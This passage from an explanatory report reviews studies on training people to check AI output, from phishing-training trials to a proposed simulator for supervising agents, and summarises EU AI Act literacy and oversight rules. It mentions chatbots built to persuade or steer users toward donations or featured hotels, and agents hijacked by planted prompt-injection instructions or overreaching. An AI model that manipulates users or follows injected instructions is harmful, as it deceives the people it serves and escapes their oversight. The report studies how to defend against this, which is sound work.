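| Did not attend | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 |

The workshop group rejected more prompts of both kinds than the other pupils did, but the difference was larger for poor prompts. This suggests that the workshop group was better at telling the two kinds apart, although chance could explain why the difference was larger. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are firmer evidence, because the workshop group's judgements depended more on the quality of the prompt. The workshop group also asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time after using a poor prompt, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils.

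The researchers could not assign pupils at random, so they assigned whole classes by timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have differed from those who took it. The test came only two days after the workshop and involved a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) assigned 274 American adults to two groups at random, but tested them in the same session as the training. About half played the part of a language model being trained. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between responses, and some exercises covered how models persuade people. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards featured hotels.

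The role-players rated their own AI literacy about 4 points higher on a scale from 10 to 70. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity, so they may have become harder to persuade of anything.

Fan and colleagues argue that the response was more selective than that. Among people who agreed to pay, role-players gave more to the charity than the others did ($71.81 against $62.54 on average) and less to the chatbot that named no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused as well as how much the rest gave.

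### A fuller explanation followed by more errors

If people check poorly because they don't know how a system works, explaining it should help. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Participants wrote a job application letter with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue whenever they pressed a key. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

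Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Those who watched the longer video answered more questions correctly about how the assistant worked. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how many instructions they gave.

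The group given the fuller explanation wrote letters with more errors and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent. The longer video also mentioned that software filtered the suggestions first. That filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but viewers could have taken it for quality control.

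Several facts weigh against concluding that understanding makes people careless. The result was the opposite in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions accepted after the fuller explanation were faulty, compared with 22% after the basic one. In the main experiment, the group given the fuller explanation had 10 native English speakers, while the other group had 16. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but the check they describe did not cover errors in the finished letters. The share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, which is the closest measure of how well people told good suggestions from faulty ones, did not differ significantly between the groups.

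The fuller video explained how the assistant worked but not how it failed. Most participants in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so they can't have accepted those suggestions simply because they didn't know the assistant made mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correctly understanding how an assistant works does not automatically make people better at checking its suggestions. A lesson on where to look for mistakes might have worked better.

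### AI literacy and judging one's own work

People who think they understand AI well may be slightly worse at judging how well they have done with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 problems from an American law school admission test. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Those who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, though the link was weak.

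The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, and it was 0.20 among the 245 people who used ChatGPT in a second study. Technical understanding therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants rated their own AI literacy after the test, and a generally confident person may rate both their knowledge and their score highly. Nobody took a course, so the result does not show that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident.

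People also overestimated their scores when they worked without AI. In the second study, participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and a group working without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9.

The second study also found that when people claimed more technical understanding, their confidence was a slightly poorer guide to which of their answers were right. This is a more direct reason for concern, because users rely on that confidence to decide which of an agent's actions to check again. The link is uncertain, since the first study found no significant one.

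Feedback can change how people use AI without improving how well they judge their own performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it to an AI assistant. The feedback did not significantly improve their predictions of their test scores or how well their confidence tracked whether an answer was right.

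### Eight months of simulated phishing

Much larger trials of phishing training test behaviour during ordinary work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Between January and October 2023, each employee received one email a month for eight months.

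The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked a fake link saw only an error page. The other four groups saw a training page, which gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on. In each case, the page was either static text or an interactive exercise with questions. The click rates in the table are simple averages over the ten emails.

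| Training after a click | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | n/a |
| General advice, static | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Advice on that email, static | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Advice on that email, interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% |

Training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or roughly one fewer click for every 60 emails. The effect was statistically significant, but the content of the email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

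The four types of training produced almost the same click rates, but the type seemed to matter among people who finished the training. Employees who had completed at least one interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who saw the same kind of page and did not finish. Completing a static session brought no such benefit, and each additional one was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues argue that if the benefit came only from more careful people finishing the training, it should have appeared with static pages too. This is reasonable, but finishing an interactive session required answering every question, which may have selected for more careful people than scrolling to the end of a static page did.

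Few employees received a good lesson, so the small overall effect doesn't show that good lessons are useless. Only employees who clicked saw any training, so about nine in ten saw none in a typical month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

The hospital system also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. This suggests the course had no short-lived benefit, though the comparison could not detect a lasting benefit shared by everyone who had ever taken it.

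Other trials suggest that phishing training works mainly by getting people's attention. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that training helped by reminding employees of the threat, and that few of them read the content. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees saw a training page if they clicked on a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training protected people better than rule-based training against a fake email sent ten days later.

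All of these results concern how people respond to fake emails. Ho and colleagues did not record what employees did with genuine ones, so an employee who stopped clicking on any link would have counted as a success. The trial therefore can't show whether training made anyone better at telling fake emails from genuine ones.

### What carries over from phishing to agents

People who use agents will probably engage with training as little as the hospital staff did. The staff were trying to do their jobs when the fake emails arrived, and agent users are also busy with something else. An employer who offers a voluntary page of advice about prompt injection can expect many users to close it. The trials also show why a control group is essential. If the hospital system had sent the holiday email first and the password notice last, clicks would have fallen sharply even if nobody had learned anything.

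Lessons about phishing are less likely to help people with agents. An employee can examine a suspicious email's sender and link, but the user of a manipulated agent doesn't see the attacker's text directly. She would have to learn to check the agent's claims and actions against her request and against sources she can inspect.

An employee who is too busy to open a phishing email is safe from it, whereas a hijacked agent continues while its user is too busy to look, unless it has stopped to ask permission. Some of the people who did not click in the hospital trial may never have read the emails, so even its modest results may be too optimistic as a guide to agents.

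Realistic drills would also be harder to run. An employer can send a fake email to anyone, but testing whether staff notice a hijacked agent requires an agent that follows the planted instruction. Some current products resisted every injection in tests that Anthropic commissioned. The employer would have to use a weaker agent or script one to misbehave, and staff might notice the difference.

### Practising on simulated failures

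The "security flight simulator" that Li and colleagues propose avoids several of these problems. Everyone would take part, not just people who had already made a mistake, and they would practise supervising an agent instead of reading about it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) makes a theoretical case for this kind of practice. In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. The paper applies this idea to AI and argues that people need to experience AI failures as well as hear about them.

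There is some indirect support for practice. The French pupils had practised on tasks unlike those in their test, and programmers fixed more silent faults after seeing how well their first solutions had worked. None of this shows that practice works better than an equally long explanation, because nobody compared the two.

The main danger is that practice will only make people use agents less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI system to create diagrams. The AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, on either easy or hard tasks. People who saw more errors used it less, which is sensible if the errors reflect its true reliability. But a simulator in which every session contains an attack would make agents seem to fail more often than they do. Most practice sessions should therefore contain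 no failure, and learners should find out when they have stopped a good action as well as when they have missed a bad one.

A fair trial would assign people at random to four groups. The first would practise on simulated failures, and the second would spend the same time on a lesson about how agents fail. The third would get only a short reminder that agents can be manipulated, because reminders seem to explain much of the benefit of phishing training. The fourth would take an unrelated course.

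The researchers would test everyone six weeks later. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of a single security session had disappeared after a month, so a test on the same day would prove little. Each person would supervise an agent through 16 tasks during a normal working week. One task would contain a manipulation, one an overreach and one a mistake, all unlike those used in the training. The other 13 would contain no failure. Participants would have agreed to take part but would not know when the failures were coming. The researchers would record which of the agent's actions each participant stopped before those actions took effect, and how long each participant spent checking.

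If practice raised the share of manipulated actions stopped from 20% to 30%, that would count as success only if false alarms stayed near their old level. If false alarms also rose from 5% to 9%, d′, which measures how well users tell manipulated actions from normal ones, would be almost unchanged. With about 290 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 30%. Each group would also complete about 3,800 tasks without a failure, enough to distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate from a 9% one.

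Even if training clearly worked, it might not be worthwhile. By Herley's test, a two-hour course has to prevent losses worth more than two hours of each person's time, plus any extra time they later spend on checks. The course may pass this test for staff who let agents handle payments but not for those who use agents to draft text.

### What European law requires

The European Union relaxed its AI literacy requirement for companies in 2026. Article 4 of its AI Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July and in effect from 27 July, amended the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others who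 act for them, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An agent that recommends job candidates could fall under this article, but one that sorts a private inbox normally would not.

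Companies may not have to comply with Article 14 for another year. In May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Toolmint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin confirms in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) that the approved law changed some deadlines.

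Neither article requires evidence that training has changed what people do. Under Article 4, a company could probably count an annual online course as a measure, even if its staff supervised agents no better afterwards. Article 14 is stricter because it requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively, and a regulator could reasonably ask for test results. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many correct results they may reject.
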